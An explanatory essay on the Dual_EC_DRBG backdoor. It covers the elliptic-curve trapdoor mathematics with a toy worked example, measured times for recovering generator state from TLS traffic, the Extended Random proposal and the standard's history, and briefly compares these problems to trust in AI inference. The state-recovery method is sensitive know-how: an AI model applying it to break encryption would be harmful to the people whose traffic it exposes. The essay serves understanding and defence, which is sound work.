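# What backdoored random number generators teach about trusting AI infrastructure

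## What is a random number generator, and what does it mean to backdoor one?

A random number generator (RNG) is a device or program that produces numbers meant to be unpredictable. Simulations, games and lotteries use these numbers, and cryptography depends on them for the secrets that protect bank transfers, software updates and private messages. If an outsider can predict the numbers, the encryption built on them protects nothing, however strong the mathematics. Several widely used generators have turned out to be predictable, one because of its design and others because someone tampered with a product or made a mistake. AI systems also use random numbers, both in training and when a language model picks each word. They raise a similar problem of trust, since most users depend on machinery that they cannot inspect and whose output looks normal whether or not something is wrong.

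*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) divides the random numbers in cryptographic protocols into secrets and nonces. A secret serves as a key and is valuable only because nobody else can guess it. A nonce is often sent unencrypted, and the sender and receiver use it only once, for instance to stop an eavesdropper from passing off a recorded message as a new one.

Most nonces only have to be fresh, but some must also be unpredictable. *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems* (Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), a US standard for signing documents electronically. An attacker who can predict the nonce for one DSA signature, or who finds two signatures made with the same key and the same nonce, can work out the signer's permanent key. DSA therefore needs good random numbers for every signature, while the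 older RSA method needs them only when the user creates a key.

### From physical noise to a stream of numbers

Computers follow instructions exactly, so unpredictability has to come from outside the program. Current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides its sources into physical ones, such as thermal noise in a purpose-built circuit, and non-physical ones, such as the system clock, the contents of memory and a user's mouse movements. Barker, Kelsey and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions*, consider physical sources generally more reliable because it is hard to measure how unpredictable a person or a network is.

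The amount of real unpredictability in a value is its entropy, measured in bits. NIST uses a cautious version called min-entropy, which depends only on the likeliest value:

min-entropy = −log₂(probability of the likeliest value)

A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy. Barker and colleagues give the example of a source whose 8-bit samples each carry at least 5 bits of entropy. An attacker's best guess at such a sample has at most a 1 in 32 chance of being right, compared with 1 in 256 for a perfect source. A system that needs 256 bits of entropy therefore has to collect 52 samples instead of 32.

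Min-entropy depends only on the most likely value because an average over all values can hide how easy a key is to guess. *Randomness Requirements for Security* (Eastlake, Schiller and Crocker, 2005) gives the example of a generator of 128-bit keys that outputs zero half of the time and a random key the other half. By Claude Shannon's formula, which averages over all possible values, these keys hold about 64 bits of information. Their min-entropy is only 1 bit, because an attacker who tries zero breaks half of them.

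Physical noise is slow to collect and often biased, so systems clean it up and condense it into a short secret called the seed. The seed starts a pseudorandom number generator (PRNG), an algorithm that stretches it into a long stream that looks random. Eastlake and colleagues estimate that a few hundred random bits at start-up, or once a day, are enough if the PRNG is strong.

A PRNG keeps a secret value s, called its internal state. At each step it outputs g(s) and then replaces s with f(s), where f and g are fixed functions that anyone may know. A seed s₀ therefore yields the outputs g(s₀), g(f(s₀)), g(f(f(s₀))) and so on. Nothing after the seed is random unless the system adds fresh entropy.

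A toy generator shows the danger. Suppose the state is a number from 0 to 15, and f multiplies it by 5, adds 3 and takes the remainder after division by 16. Starting from the seed 7, the first five states are 7, 6, 1, 8 and 11. If g outputs the whole state, anyone who sees a 6 knows that 1, 8 and 11 come next. A secure PRNG needs a far larger state and a function g that nobody can feasibly reverse to recover the state.

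That second requirement matters because one generator often supplies both public and secret numbers. In TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, each connection begins with random values sent unencrypted, and the same generator may then produce the material for the keys. The IETF, which develops the main internet protocols, warns in its 2026 revision of TLS 1.3 that if the generator is broken, an attacker may be able to use the public values to work out its internal state, and then the keys. It suggests using separate generators for public and private values as extra protection.

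### Looking random and being unpredictable

Statistical tests check a generator's output for patterns, such as more ones than zeros or sequences that appear too often. A generator can pass all of these tests and still be useless for security.

Suppose a PRNG uses an excellent cipher internally but takes a seed of only 16 bits. Each 128-bit key it produces looks random, but there are only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible seeds, and each seed always gives the same stream. An attacker can run the same algorithm from each seed until one produces the right key, which takes about 32,768 tries on average. At a million tries per second, testing every seed takes less than a tenth of a second, while testing all 2¹²⁸ keys would take about 10²⁵ years. The Debian bug, an accidental change to a widely used encryption library, left many computers with even fewer possible starting points.

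Eastlake and colleagues describe another generator with excellent statistics but no security. It uses AES, the standard US cipher, to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a key that everyone knows. Conversely, die rolls stored as text characters fail statistical tests badly because most of the bits never change, even though nobody can predict the next roll.

Cryptographers therefore define security by what an adversary can do. Let X be a generator's output, let Y be truly random bits of the same length, and let D be any program that reads a string and answers 1 or 0. In the definition that Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues, in *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators*, use, X and Y are computationally indistinguishable if every D that runs within a time limit t satisfies

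|Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1]| ≤ ε

for some very small ε. In words, no feasible program behaves noticeably differently on the two inputs. A cryptographically secure PRNG is one whose output is computationally indistinguishable from true randomness.

The generator with the 16-bit seed fails this test. Suppose D tries all 65,536 seeds and returns 1 if one of them reproduces the string. Given 128 bits of the generator's output, D always returns 1. Given 128 truly random bits, it returns 1 with probability at most 2¹⁶/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻¹¹², so the gap between the two probabilities is almost 1.

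Barker and colleagues give a numerical standard for a good generator. If a generator has s bits of security, an adversary who can make 2ʷ guesses at its internal state should have a probability of at most 1/2 + 2^(w−s−1) + ε of telling it from an ideal source, where ε is at most 2⁻³². For s = 128 and even 2⁸⁰ guesses, the middle term is only 2⁻⁴⁹, so the adversary can do almost no better than tossing a coin.

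### Backdoor, sabotage or mistake

In this definition, D may be given the algorithm and all its public constants, but not any secret the designer may have used to choose those constants. This leaves room for a backdoor, a hidden property that gives its owner an ability other users lack and do not know about. Dodis and colleagues model a backdoored PRNG as a generator whose set-up procedure produces public constants together with a trapdoor key, the secret number needed to use the backdoor. The output is indistinguishable from random to anyone without the key. In the strongest version, someone with the key can recover the internal state from the output and compute all later output.

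They also prove that such generators are equivalent to public-key encryption whose encrypted messages look like random bits. Each output can serve as an encrypted message about the generator's next state, which only the holder of the trapdoor key can read. A generator can therefore meet the full mathematical definition of security against everyone except the key holder. Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST standardised in 2006, follows this pattern, though imperfectly, because its output is slightly biased.

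A generator can be predictable without having a backdoor of this sort. A saboteur may weaken one product that uses a sound design by changing its code or hardware, or a programmer may do the same damage by accident. The categories overlap, because a saboteur can also plant a backdoor in a product that had none. Schneier and colleagues use "saboteur" for whoever introduced the weakness, regardless of intention. This includes the Debian developer, whom they have no reason to suspect of anything but an honest mistake.

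The outputs alone often cannot show that any of these happened, let alone which one. A well-made backdoored generator is designed so that its output looks random to anyone without the key. A generator with too little entropy also looks fine, unless someone already suspects it and tries the possible seeds, or compares many machines and finds repeated values. Bad random numbers also rarely stop a system from working. Schneier and colleagues note that a saboteur runs less risk with the generator than with other parts of a cryptographic system, which testers can check against a second implementation. Two correct implementations of a cipher give the same output for the same input, so a mismatch reveals a fault, but two independently seeded generators should differ even when both work correctly.

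Telling sabotage from error is harder still, because a faulty line of code produces the same numbers whether or not its author intended the fault. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as correspondence, contracts or the history of who changed the code.

A saboteur faces a trade-off between controlling who can exploit a weakness and avoiding blame for it. Schneier and colleagues rate the two cases on several scales, though their ratings are subjective. The Dual_EC weakness gives its owner a high degree of control, since nobody can exploit it without the trapdoor key. But it required cooperation among many people, and there is no innocent reason to hold such a key. The Debian weakness needed only one developer and is very easy to excuse, but any attacker could use it once it became public. An intelligence agency that wants to keep rivals out has reason to prefer a weakness like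 Dual_EC's, while someone who mainly fears getting caught has reason to prefer one like Debian's.

### Where AI systems draw random numbers

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure, the sampler, then chooses the next token.

Suppose three possible tokens, A, B and C, have logits 2, 1 and 0. The usual conversion makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to its logit, which gives A 66.5%, B 24.5% and C 9.0%. Temperature, T, controls how strongly the sampler favours the most likely tokens. The sampler divides the logits by T before the conversion, so T = 0.5 raises A's probability to 86.7%. Two other settings remove unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose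 probabilities add up to at least p. In this example, top-k with k = 2 and top-p with p = 0.9 both exclude C.

For the draw itself, most modern software for running models relies on the Gumbel-max rule, according to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*. A PRNG produces one noise value per token from the seed, the sampler adds T times that noise to each logit, and the token with the largest total wins. The noise follows a particular bell-like but lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution. To get it, the software takes a number u between 0 and 1 from the PRNG and computes −ln(−ln u). Suppose the seed gives u = 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5:

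| Token | Logit | Noise | Total at T = 1 | Total at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −0.19 | 1.81 | 1.91 |
| B | 1 | 1.50 | **2.50** | 1.75 |
| C | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

With the same seed, the sampler picks B at T = 1, even though A has the higher logit, but picks A at T = 0.5. Over many seeds at T = 1, the three tokens come up about 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% of the time.

The logits, settings and seed together determine which token the sampler picks. In cryptography, the same determinism lets an attacker who learns a generator's seed predict its output, but a sampler's seed does not usually have to be secret. Two correct copies of a model that share a seed should agree on nearly every token, apart from small rounding differences between machines, so an outside checker can compare their outputs.

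Building a model also depends on random numbers. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) lists several uses, including splitting data into training and test sets, choosing examples for each training step and setting the model's initial weights (the numbers that training then adjusts). Most of these uses need speed and the right statistical distribution more than secrecy. Differential privacy, which hides individual people's data by adding random noise, is an exception because it needs a cryptographically secure generator.

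The sampling layer of an AI system consists of all these draws, whether they happen in training, in testing or in choosing output tokens. The inference layer is the hardware and software that run a trained model to answer requests. A customer who rents access to a model usually sees only the text it returns, and has to trust the provider to use the promised weights, numerical precision and sampling settings. To check, someone needs to compare the provider's outputs with those of a reference implementation, which is a trusted copy of the model and its software.

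The provenance layer consists of the watermarks, digital signatures and records that show where a model or an output came from. The signatures depend on secret keys that come from ordinary cryptographic random number generators, which have all the weaknesses described above.

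## How did the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor work?

Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator), or Dual EC, is a PRNG that the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed and NIST published as a standard in 2006. "Dual" refers to its two public constants, P and Q. In a short talk at the Crypto conference in August 2007, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, Microsoft cryptographers Shumow and Ferguson showed that whoever chose P and Q could have kept a secret number that let them predict later outputs after seeing about one.

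### Two points on a curve

An elliptic curve here is the set of pairs (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ − 3x + b, where b is a constant and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. A fixed rule for adding two points on the curve gives a third. Adding s copies of a point P gives the point sP. This is quick even when s is a 256-bit number, because repeated doubling reduces the work to a few hundred steps. Recovering s from P and sP is called the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. On P-256, the smallest of the three curves in the standard, the best known methods for ordinary computers need about 2¹²⁸ steps, far more than they can carry out.

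Dual EC uses this one-way property twice. Write x(R) for the x-coordinate of a point R, and sᵢ for the current internal state. Then:

output: rᵢ = x(sᵢQ), without its top 16 bits

next state: sᵢ₊₁ = x(sᵢP)

On P-256, the state has 256 bits and each output has 240 bits, or 30 bytes. Both functions are hard to reverse, so nobody can feasibly work out sᵢ from the output. However, an attacker who knows sᵢP can predict later outputs without knowing sᵢ.

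### From one output to the next state

Suppose that P = dQ and that the attacker knows d. The attacker reconstructs the point sᵢQ from the output and multiplies it by d:

d(sᵢQ) = sᵢ(dQ) = sᵢP

The x-coordinate of this point is the generator's next state. Once the attacker has used the trapdoor key, d, to find that state, they can compute the same later outputs as the victim, including those the victim keeps secret.

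The same attack works on a small scale with powers modulo 23, where raising a number to the power s replaces multiplying a point by s. If Q = 5 and d = 3, then P = 5³ = 125, which is 10 modulo 23. If the state is 7, the output is 5⁷ = 17 and the next state is 10⁷ = 14, both modulo 23. An attacker who knows d and sees only the output 17 can compute 17³ = 14, which is the next state, without learning that the previous state was 7. The next output is 5¹⁴ = 13, and 13³ = 12 gives the state after that. Someone without d would first have to find the power of 5 that equals 10. That takes moments modulo 23, but the equivalent problem on P-256 is infeasible.

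A designer can set this up even if P is already fixed. *The basic back door*, a web page by researchers who studied Dual EC, explains that the designer picks a secret number e, publishes Q = eP and computes d as the inverse of e. In the toy example, e is 15 because 10¹⁵ = 5 modulo 23.

The real generator drops 16 bits from each output, so the attacker has to try all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways of filling them in. Only about half of these give the x-coordinate of a point on the curve, which leaves about 32,768 candidates. The attacker computes a possible next state from each candidate and keeps the one that produces the generator's following output.

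Shumow and Ferguson tried this on P-256, using their own d and a matching Q. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state. They claimed that the generator's security depended on a single discrete logarithm problem, and said they did not know whether the designer already had the answer. They stated explicitly that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor.

They also suggested two repairs. The generator could drop about half the bits of each x-coordinate instead of 16, which on P-256 would leave an attacker 2¹²⁸ possibilities to try. Or each copy of the generator could use its own random Q, so that no single secret would work against every copy.

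### Extra input and the 2007 revision

NIST's standard lets users mix extra input, such as the time or fresh entropy, into the state whenever they request random numbers. In the June 2006 version, doing so often blocked the backdoor, even if the attacker knew the extra input.

The reason is the order of the steps. After producing an output from the state sᵢ, the 2006 version left the state at sᵢ until the next request. It then combined sᵢ with a hash (a short digest) of the extra input using XOR, which flips the bits of sᵢ wherever the hash has a 1, and only then multiplied by P. The attacker knows sᵢP but not sᵢ, so they cannot work out the result of flipping bits in sᵢ.

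In the toy example, suppose the hash is 4 and the attacker knows it. The victim XORs the current state, 7, with 4 to get 3, so the next state is 10³ = 11. The attacker has 14, which is 10⁷, and would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem again to recover the 7.

A March 2007 revision added one more update at the end of every request. After it outputs 17, the generator now moves to state 14 before it stops. At the next request, it combines 14 with 4 to get 10, and the next state is 10¹⁰ = 16. The attacker already has 14 from 17³ and can repeat these steps. Extra input now protects the user only if the attacker cannot guess it.

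The backdoor still worked in the 2006 version when a program supplied no extra input, and many programs supply none. It also worked within any single request for more than 30 bytes, because extra input enters only at the start of a request.

The official purpose of the change was "backtracking resistance", meaning that someone who steals the current state should not be able to compute earlier outputs. The 2006 version had a small gap, since a thief who copied the state could recompute the most recent output until the next request that supplied extra input. But Bernstein and colleagues point out that the designers could have closed this gap by having the generator absorb the next extra input immediately after each output and then update the state. This would have been simpler and faster, and it would not have restored the backdoor.

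*Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014) proposes that the NSA's original design had no extra input, and that NIST, unaware of the backdoor, added it to match the other generators in the standard. In this account, the NSA then noticed the problem and persuaded NIST to make the change. The theory fits the technical details, but it is still an inference about motive, and the page asks NIST to explain the history publicly.

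### How well it worked against real software

An eavesdropper can use the backdoor only if enough Dual EC output appears in network traffic. The public values at the start of a TLS connection include 28 random bytes from the server and often a 32-byte session identifier. The attacker wants the secret number from which the server and client derive their encryption keys.

Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) tested four software libraries in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*. The C and Java versions of RSA Security's BSAFE used Dual EC by default, while OpenSSL and Microsoft's SChannel used it only if someone switched it on.

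The researchers did not know d for the official points, so they kept P and replaced Q with a point for which they did know it. (Someone had already made the same kind of substitution in firewalls sold by Juniper, but this became public only in 2015.) They then recorded connections and tried to recover the generator's state from the public values alone. To check a candidate state, they computed the server's secret number from it and compared the matching public value with the one that the server had sent. These are the worst-case times on a cluster of 16 processors:

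| Library | What the attacker had to guess | Worst-case time |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE-C | 16 missing bits and where the output block started | about 2 seconds |
| BSAFE-Java | 32 missing bits | 64 minutes |
| SChannel, with earlier connections available | 32 missing bits | 63 minutes |
| SChannel, with one connection only | 16 missing bits and part of the session identifier | 183 minutes |
| OpenSSL after repair, process number known | 16 missing bits and the time in microseconds | about 1 second |
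| OpenSSL after repair, process number unknown | the same, plus the process number | 83 minutes |

Small programming decisions account for most of these differences. BSAFE-C took the session identifier and the 28 random bytes from one continuous stretch of output, so an eavesdropper saw a complete 30-byte block and the beginning of the next. BSAFE-Java revealed only 28 bytes of each block, so an eavesdropper had to guess the other two, which multiplied the number of candidates by 65,536.

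OpenSSL was the only library that supplied extra input: the time, a counter and the program's process ID. The server sends the time in seconds openly, but the attacker has to guess the rest. Both OpenSSL times in the table assume the attacker knows the counter, and each unknown bit of it doubles the work. With ten unknown bits, the 83-minute attack would take about 59 days.

The researchers also found two bugs. OpenSSL's government-certified version of Dual EC did not work, because a faulty self-test shut the generator down as soon as it started. The researchers had to repair it before they could attack it, and quite possibly nobody had ever used it. SChannel computed the additional 2007 update but discarded the result, so in effect it ran the 2006 version. This did not protect users, because SChannel supplied no extra input.

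An attacker with more processors could work much faster, since the candidates divide easily among them. Checkoway and colleagues estimate that about 100,000 processors could break a BSAFE or SChannel connection in roughly a second. An attacker could also decrypt connections recorded years earlier. If the server signed its messages with DSA or the elliptic-curve version, one broken connection would also reveal the server's permanent signing key, letting the attacker impersonate the server.

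It is much less clear how many people this affected. The researchers scanned the internet and received TLS responses from 21.8 million servers, only 720 of which showed the marker that BSAFE-Java adds by default. They could not count servers using BSAFE-C because it does not add this marker by default. About 2.7 million servers appeared to run SChannel, but the researchers could not tell how many of those had Dual EC enabled.

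Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, argued in a May 2014 talk that critics underestimated how hard it is to get the information the attack needs. Bernstein and colleagues quote him as saying that he had challenged them to generate their own parameters and demonstrate the attack "in real life", and that "No one has done it yet."

This was already wrong. Shumow and Ferguson had recovered the state from raw output using their own Q in 2007, and the programmer Aris Adamantiadis published a similar demonstration in December 2013. Checkoway and colleagues' paper, which describes attacks on real TLS software, is dated 7 April 2014, a month before the talk.

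George had a point about the difficulty. Checkoway and colleagues call the basic attack "highly oversimplified", and in their tests the amount of computation needed depended heavily on details that Shumow and Ferguson had not considered. They also tested modified libraries in a laboratory rather than attacking strangers' traffic. But they had to modify the libraries only because they lacked the official d, and someone who had it could run the same attacks on the unmodified versions of BSAFE and SChannel.

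### What Extended Random would have changed

Ordinary TLS connections reveal slightly less generator output than is ideal for an attacker with the trapdoor key. A proposal first submitted to the IETF in 2008 would have removed this obstacle. The proposal, *Extended Random Values for TLS* (Rescorla and Salter, 2009), describes an optional feature that lets the client and server each send up to 65,535 extra bytes of public random data. Salter worked for the NSA, and the US Department of Defense requested and funded the work. The department's stated reason was that public random values should be at least twice as long as the security level, so 128-bit security would need 256 bits instead of TLS's 224.

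The extra bytes do no harm with a sound generator, but with Dual EC on P-256, Bernstein and colleagues calculate that they reduce the number of candidates an attacker must check from about 2³¹ to 2¹⁵. This matters much more to someone attacking millions of connections than to someone attacking one. On the two larger curves, the attack is possible only with the extra bytes. For example, a block of output on P-521 has 504 bits, and the 28 public bytes reveal only 224 of them, which leaves 280 bits, too many to guess.

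Bernstein and colleagues also reject the official reason. Even a server that generated 10¹⁸ random values of 224 bits would have less than a 1 in 10³¹ chance of ever repeating one. *Extended Random*, another web page on the Dual EC research, says the NSA may have wrongly believed that the feature made TLS safer, or may have wanted to make Dual EC easier to exploit. Rescorla may not have known the reason. Green (2017) writes in *The strange story of "Extended Random"* that the NSA hired Rescorla as a contractor to produce a decent proposal and did not tell him its motives.

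The IETF never adopted Extended Random, but RSA Security built it into BSAFE anyway. In 2014 Checkoway and colleagues found the code in BSAFE-Java, but it was switched off, and they had no evidence that any version had shipped with it enabled. That evidence emerged by accident three years later, when Google's Chrome browser began using a draft of TLS 1.3 and some Canon printers stopped responding properly. Benjamin (2017), in *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome*, traced the fault to BSAFE, which had given Extended Random the identification number 40, the same number TLS 1.3 used for one of its essential features.

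Green, who had worked on the 2014 study, thought the printers mattered because they were ordinary consumer products. Until then, the feature might have existed only in a special version for government customers. He still warns that absolute proof of a backdoor is almost never available, since some innocent explanation usually fits. The printers show that the feature reached the market, but not that anyone used it to decrypt traffic.

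### Why testing the output cannot reveal the backdoor

A number d with P = dQ must exist for the official points, because each of the standard's curves has a prime number of points, which guarantees such a number for every possible pair P and Q. Nobody has published d, and the public doesn't know whether anyone has it. Nobody outside the NSA can check whether the agency kept it. News reports in 2013, based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, strongly suggested that the NSA had planted the backdoor deliberately.

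A tester without d cannot tell whether the generator has a backdoor, however much output they collect. An honest designer picks Q at random, while a dishonest one picks a random secret e and publishes Q = eP. Either way, every point on the curve is equally likely, so Q doesn't reveal how the designer chose it. The two generators then run the same code, and their outputs have the same statistical properties.

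Dual EC's output does have the slight, measurable bias mentioned earlier. It arises because the generator drops too few bits, and it is there whether or not anyone knows d. In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey (2015), one of the NIST cryptographers responsible for the standard, treats the two problems separately, calling the bias a theoretical weakness and the possible backdoor a practical and very important one.

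Certification does not reliably detect the backdoor either. According to *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017), laboratories mainly rely on statistical tests and on test vectors, which are sample inputs with their correct outputs. A faithful copy of Dual EC produces all the correct outputs because the backdoor is part of the design. Checkoway and colleagues had to bypass self-tests in SChannel and OpenSSL before they could use their own Q, because the expected answers were calculated from the official points. Those tests could detect replaced constants but could not show whether the official ones were safe.

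Users can protect themselves without knowing the answer. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) describes "immunizers", which process a generator's output so that it stays secure even against someone who holds the trapdoor key. The designer can also remove the doubt by deriving the constants from a hash of a published text. Nobody can choose what a hash produces, so the designer could not have started from a secret e, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check. The standard gave no such derivation for its own P and Q. Kelsey notes that it did include a method of this kind for users who wanted their own points, but that apparently nobody ever used it.

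## How did Dual_EC_DRBG become a standard and stay one?

Dual EC reached NIST through X9, a committee that writes standards for the US financial industry under the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). X9 began work on a random number standard, X9.82, in 1998 but made little progress until 2003, the year it added Dual EC to the draft. Outsiders had to pay for ANSI standards, which discouraged independent review. Much of what the public now knows comes from emails and drafts that NIST released under freedom-of-information law, and from a 2014 report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*.

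### From a banking committee to ISO

In the summer of 2003, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was well advanced with its own standard for random number generators, which did not include Dual EC. Bernstein and colleagues found that 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved the draft, and that most of the 150 or so comments were minor corrections. Only the United States objected to the whole document, complaining that it lacked depth. The US delegation attached a 153-page replacement based on X9.82, while admitting that X9.82 needed more work. The replacement described Dual EC in full, with the same P and Q that NIST later standardised. ISO published its standard, including Dual EC, in 2005, a year before NIST did.

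NIST held a public workshop on random number generation in July 2004. Don Johnson, of the security company Entrust, presented Dual EC and argued that its "increased assurance" justified its slow speed. Three NSA employees were on the agenda. Project Bullrun's *Where does Dual EC come from?* (2014) points out, however, that neither the workshop papers nor the later standards named the algorithm's author.

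NIST's own drafters lacked the expertise to judge Dual EC's security. In an internal draft from about this time, Kelsey wrote "I'm really blowing smoke here" beside his paragraph on the subject and asked for help from "one of the NSA guys" with a background in number theory.

### The question about Q

On 27 October 2004, Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied 25 minutes later that Q was "in essence" the public key for some random private key. That private key is the secret number e in Q = eP. Anyone who kept it could compute the trapdoor key. Johnson added that the designers could have generated Q by a standard public method, but that "NSA kyboshed this idea" and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

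The email shows that someone close to the project believed the NSA had blocked the safer method, but not that anyone kept the private key. Kelsey forwarded the email to a NIST colleague, but wrote in 2014 that he had not understood its significance at the time.

Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, of the Canadian company Certicom, took part in the X9 discussions and had found the backdoor by January 2005, though they apparently did not tell the committee. Ferguson reported it to X9 in 2005, two years before his public talk with Shumow. According to Kelsey, the NSA responded that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". The agency wanted existing devices that used those points to qualify for government certification, and thought it reasonable to let other users generate their own.

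The committee did not consider the backdoor a real threat, according to Kelsey's December 2013 slides, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*. He writes that the obvious solution was to generate new points verifiably at random, but that at least one vendor had already built a product with the old ones. NIST also told the 2014 reviewers that the Department of Defense was already using the algorithm. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer and one of the reviewers, found this argument very weak. Two random number generators do not have to work together, so NIST could have approved other points without breaking any existing product.

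### Complaints about bias

NIST published its draft, SP 800-90, in December 2005 and asked for comments by 1 February 2006. In March, the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper showing that Dual EC's output was more biased than Johnson had acknowledged. He thought the bias had a modest practical effect but was inexcusable in a generator that relied on number theory for its security. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, of the Technical University of Eindhoven, improved his attack and called the generator insecure.

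Both papers missed the deadline, but NIST acted on other late comments, including one that Johnson sent on 31 March. It published the final standard in June 2006 with four generators, including Dual EC with its full bias. The standard listed Barker and Kelsey, both of NIST, as authors. Kelsey later cited it as an example of a document whose NSA coauthors appeared only in the acknowledgements.

Outputting far fewer bits at each step, as Shumow and Ferguson later suggested, would have removed both the bias and the backdoor. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who wrote another of the review's individual reports, says that the NSA told NIST the fix was unnecessary and that NIST accepted this. He suggests the NSA may have wanted to protect the backdoor. That motive is speculation, but forgoing the fix did leave the backdoor usable.

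### A public patent that nobody noticed

Certicom filed a provisional patent application on 21 January 2005. It described how to use Dual EC for "key escrow", in which a third party, such as a law enforcement agency, holds a means of decrypting messages, and gave TLS as an example of a protocol that suited escrow. It also described how to prevent escrow by deriving Q from a hash. The World Intellectual Property Organization published the later international application online on 27 July 2006, about a month after NIST issued its standard.

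The US patent office sends applications that might affect national security to defence agencies, which can ask it to keep them secret. It referred Certicom's provisional application to the Department of Defense in spring 2005, and the department recommended against secrecy in February 2006. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA, which is part of the department, knew about the backdoor by April 2005. The referral alone does not prove that anyone at the NSA read the application then, and the first reply that Bernstein and colleagues attribute to the NSA is from April 2007. But the NSA's answer to Ferguson's report suggests that it knew before NIST published the standard.

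Brown later said he had tried to make the problem public "at first quietly", through the patent and a comment in a March 2006 paper. He had expected the wider publicity that followed to persuade X9 and NIST to withdraw the default points. The patent went largely unnoticed until December 2013, when someone mentioned it on Twitter and Lange then discussed it at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference.

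### The 2007 warning

Shumow and Ferguson's talk in August 2007 attracted much more attention. That November, Schneier's Wired article *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (2007) advised readers not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. But Schneier could not see why the NSA wanted it. As a backdoor it was "public, and rather obvious", and it was so slow that he thought nobody would willingly choose it.

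NIST replied to Schneier that it would not withdraw the algorithm because it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have," the secret numbers. Preneel calls this reply evasive and thinks NIST should have investigated who generated the points and told the public. Three years earlier, Kelsey had himself asked who generated them.

### Certification and a contract

By the end of 2007 most academic cryptographers considered Dual EC dead. It stayed in products partly because of the rules for FIPS validation, the lab testing that cryptographic products must pass before US agencies can rely on them. An appendix to SP 800-90 let users generate their own P and Q but recommended against it. *The basic back door* quotes its advice to use the supplied points "to avoid using potentially weak points", which in hindsight was backwards, since generating new points was the safer choice.

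The standard also required the supplied points in any application that needed certification under FIPS 140-2, a government standard, and the official tests covered only those points. This rule was already in the June 2004 draft of X9.82, and the drafters kept it when they added the option of alternative points. A company that distrusted the NSA's points could choose another generator, but it could not get Dual EC certified with alternative points.

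Letting companies choose their own points is also risky, because a company could plant its own backdoor. The appendix reduced this risk by requiring proof that the points were random. NIST told the 2014 reviewers that more than 50 validated products included Dual EC, but cautioned that this did not mean security products used it widely.

RSA Security's choice of Dual EC as the default in BSAFE also brought it to developers who never thought about random numbers. In December 2013, Reuters published *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, in which Menn (2013) reported that the NSA had arranged a secret $10 million contract with the company. Two sources familiar with the contract told him that it set Dual EC as BSAFE's default. The payment was more than a third of the relevant division's revenue for the previous year. The technology blogger Gruber (2013) wrote that if the story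 was true, nobody would ever trust RSA again.

RSA denied that it had ever entered a contract "with the intention of weakening RSA's products" or introducing backdoors. Its chairman said in a February 2014 speech that RSA's work with the NSA had been public knowledge for nearly a decade (ASIS International, *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference*, 2014). The denial concerns RSA's intentions, so it does not rule out that the company accepted money to make a government-approved algorithm the default without knowing about the backdoor. *The strange story of "Extended Random"* also allows that RSA could have made the choice innocently, since Dual EC was a NIST standard.

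### What the Snowden documents added

On 5 September 2013, the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported on leaked documents about the NSA's "SIGINT Enabling" programme. (SIGINT, or signals intelligence, is gathered from intercepted communications.) According to one document that Felten quotes, the programme aimed, among other things, to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. The Times wrote that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the weakness the Microsoft researchers found. It added that the agency had privately called its effort to promote the standard internationally "a challenge in finesse". Bernstein and colleagues presume this refers to the takeover of the ISO draft.

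NIST contributed two of the four generators in its publication and, by Kelsey's account, extensively modified a third. This fits poorly with a claim in the leaked documents. The Benton Institute's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* quotes them as stating that the NSA "became the sole editor" of the publication. The NSA's staff may have exaggerated their own influence.

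The evidence for these claims varies in strength. NIST's records show that the NSA supplied Dual EC and its points, and Johnson's email is good evidence that the agency opposed a public method for choosing Q. The account of the RSA contract depends on unnamed sources, and the claim that the NSA engineered the weakness depends on journalists' reading of classified memos. We can only infer that the NSA kept the trapdoor key.

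The experts who reviewed the case in 2014 differed in how strongly they suspected a backdoor. The MIT cryptographer Ronald Rivest called one "almost certain", and Felten thought it highly likely. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw "no clear signs" in NIST's account that either agency had deliberately tried to weaken the algorithm.

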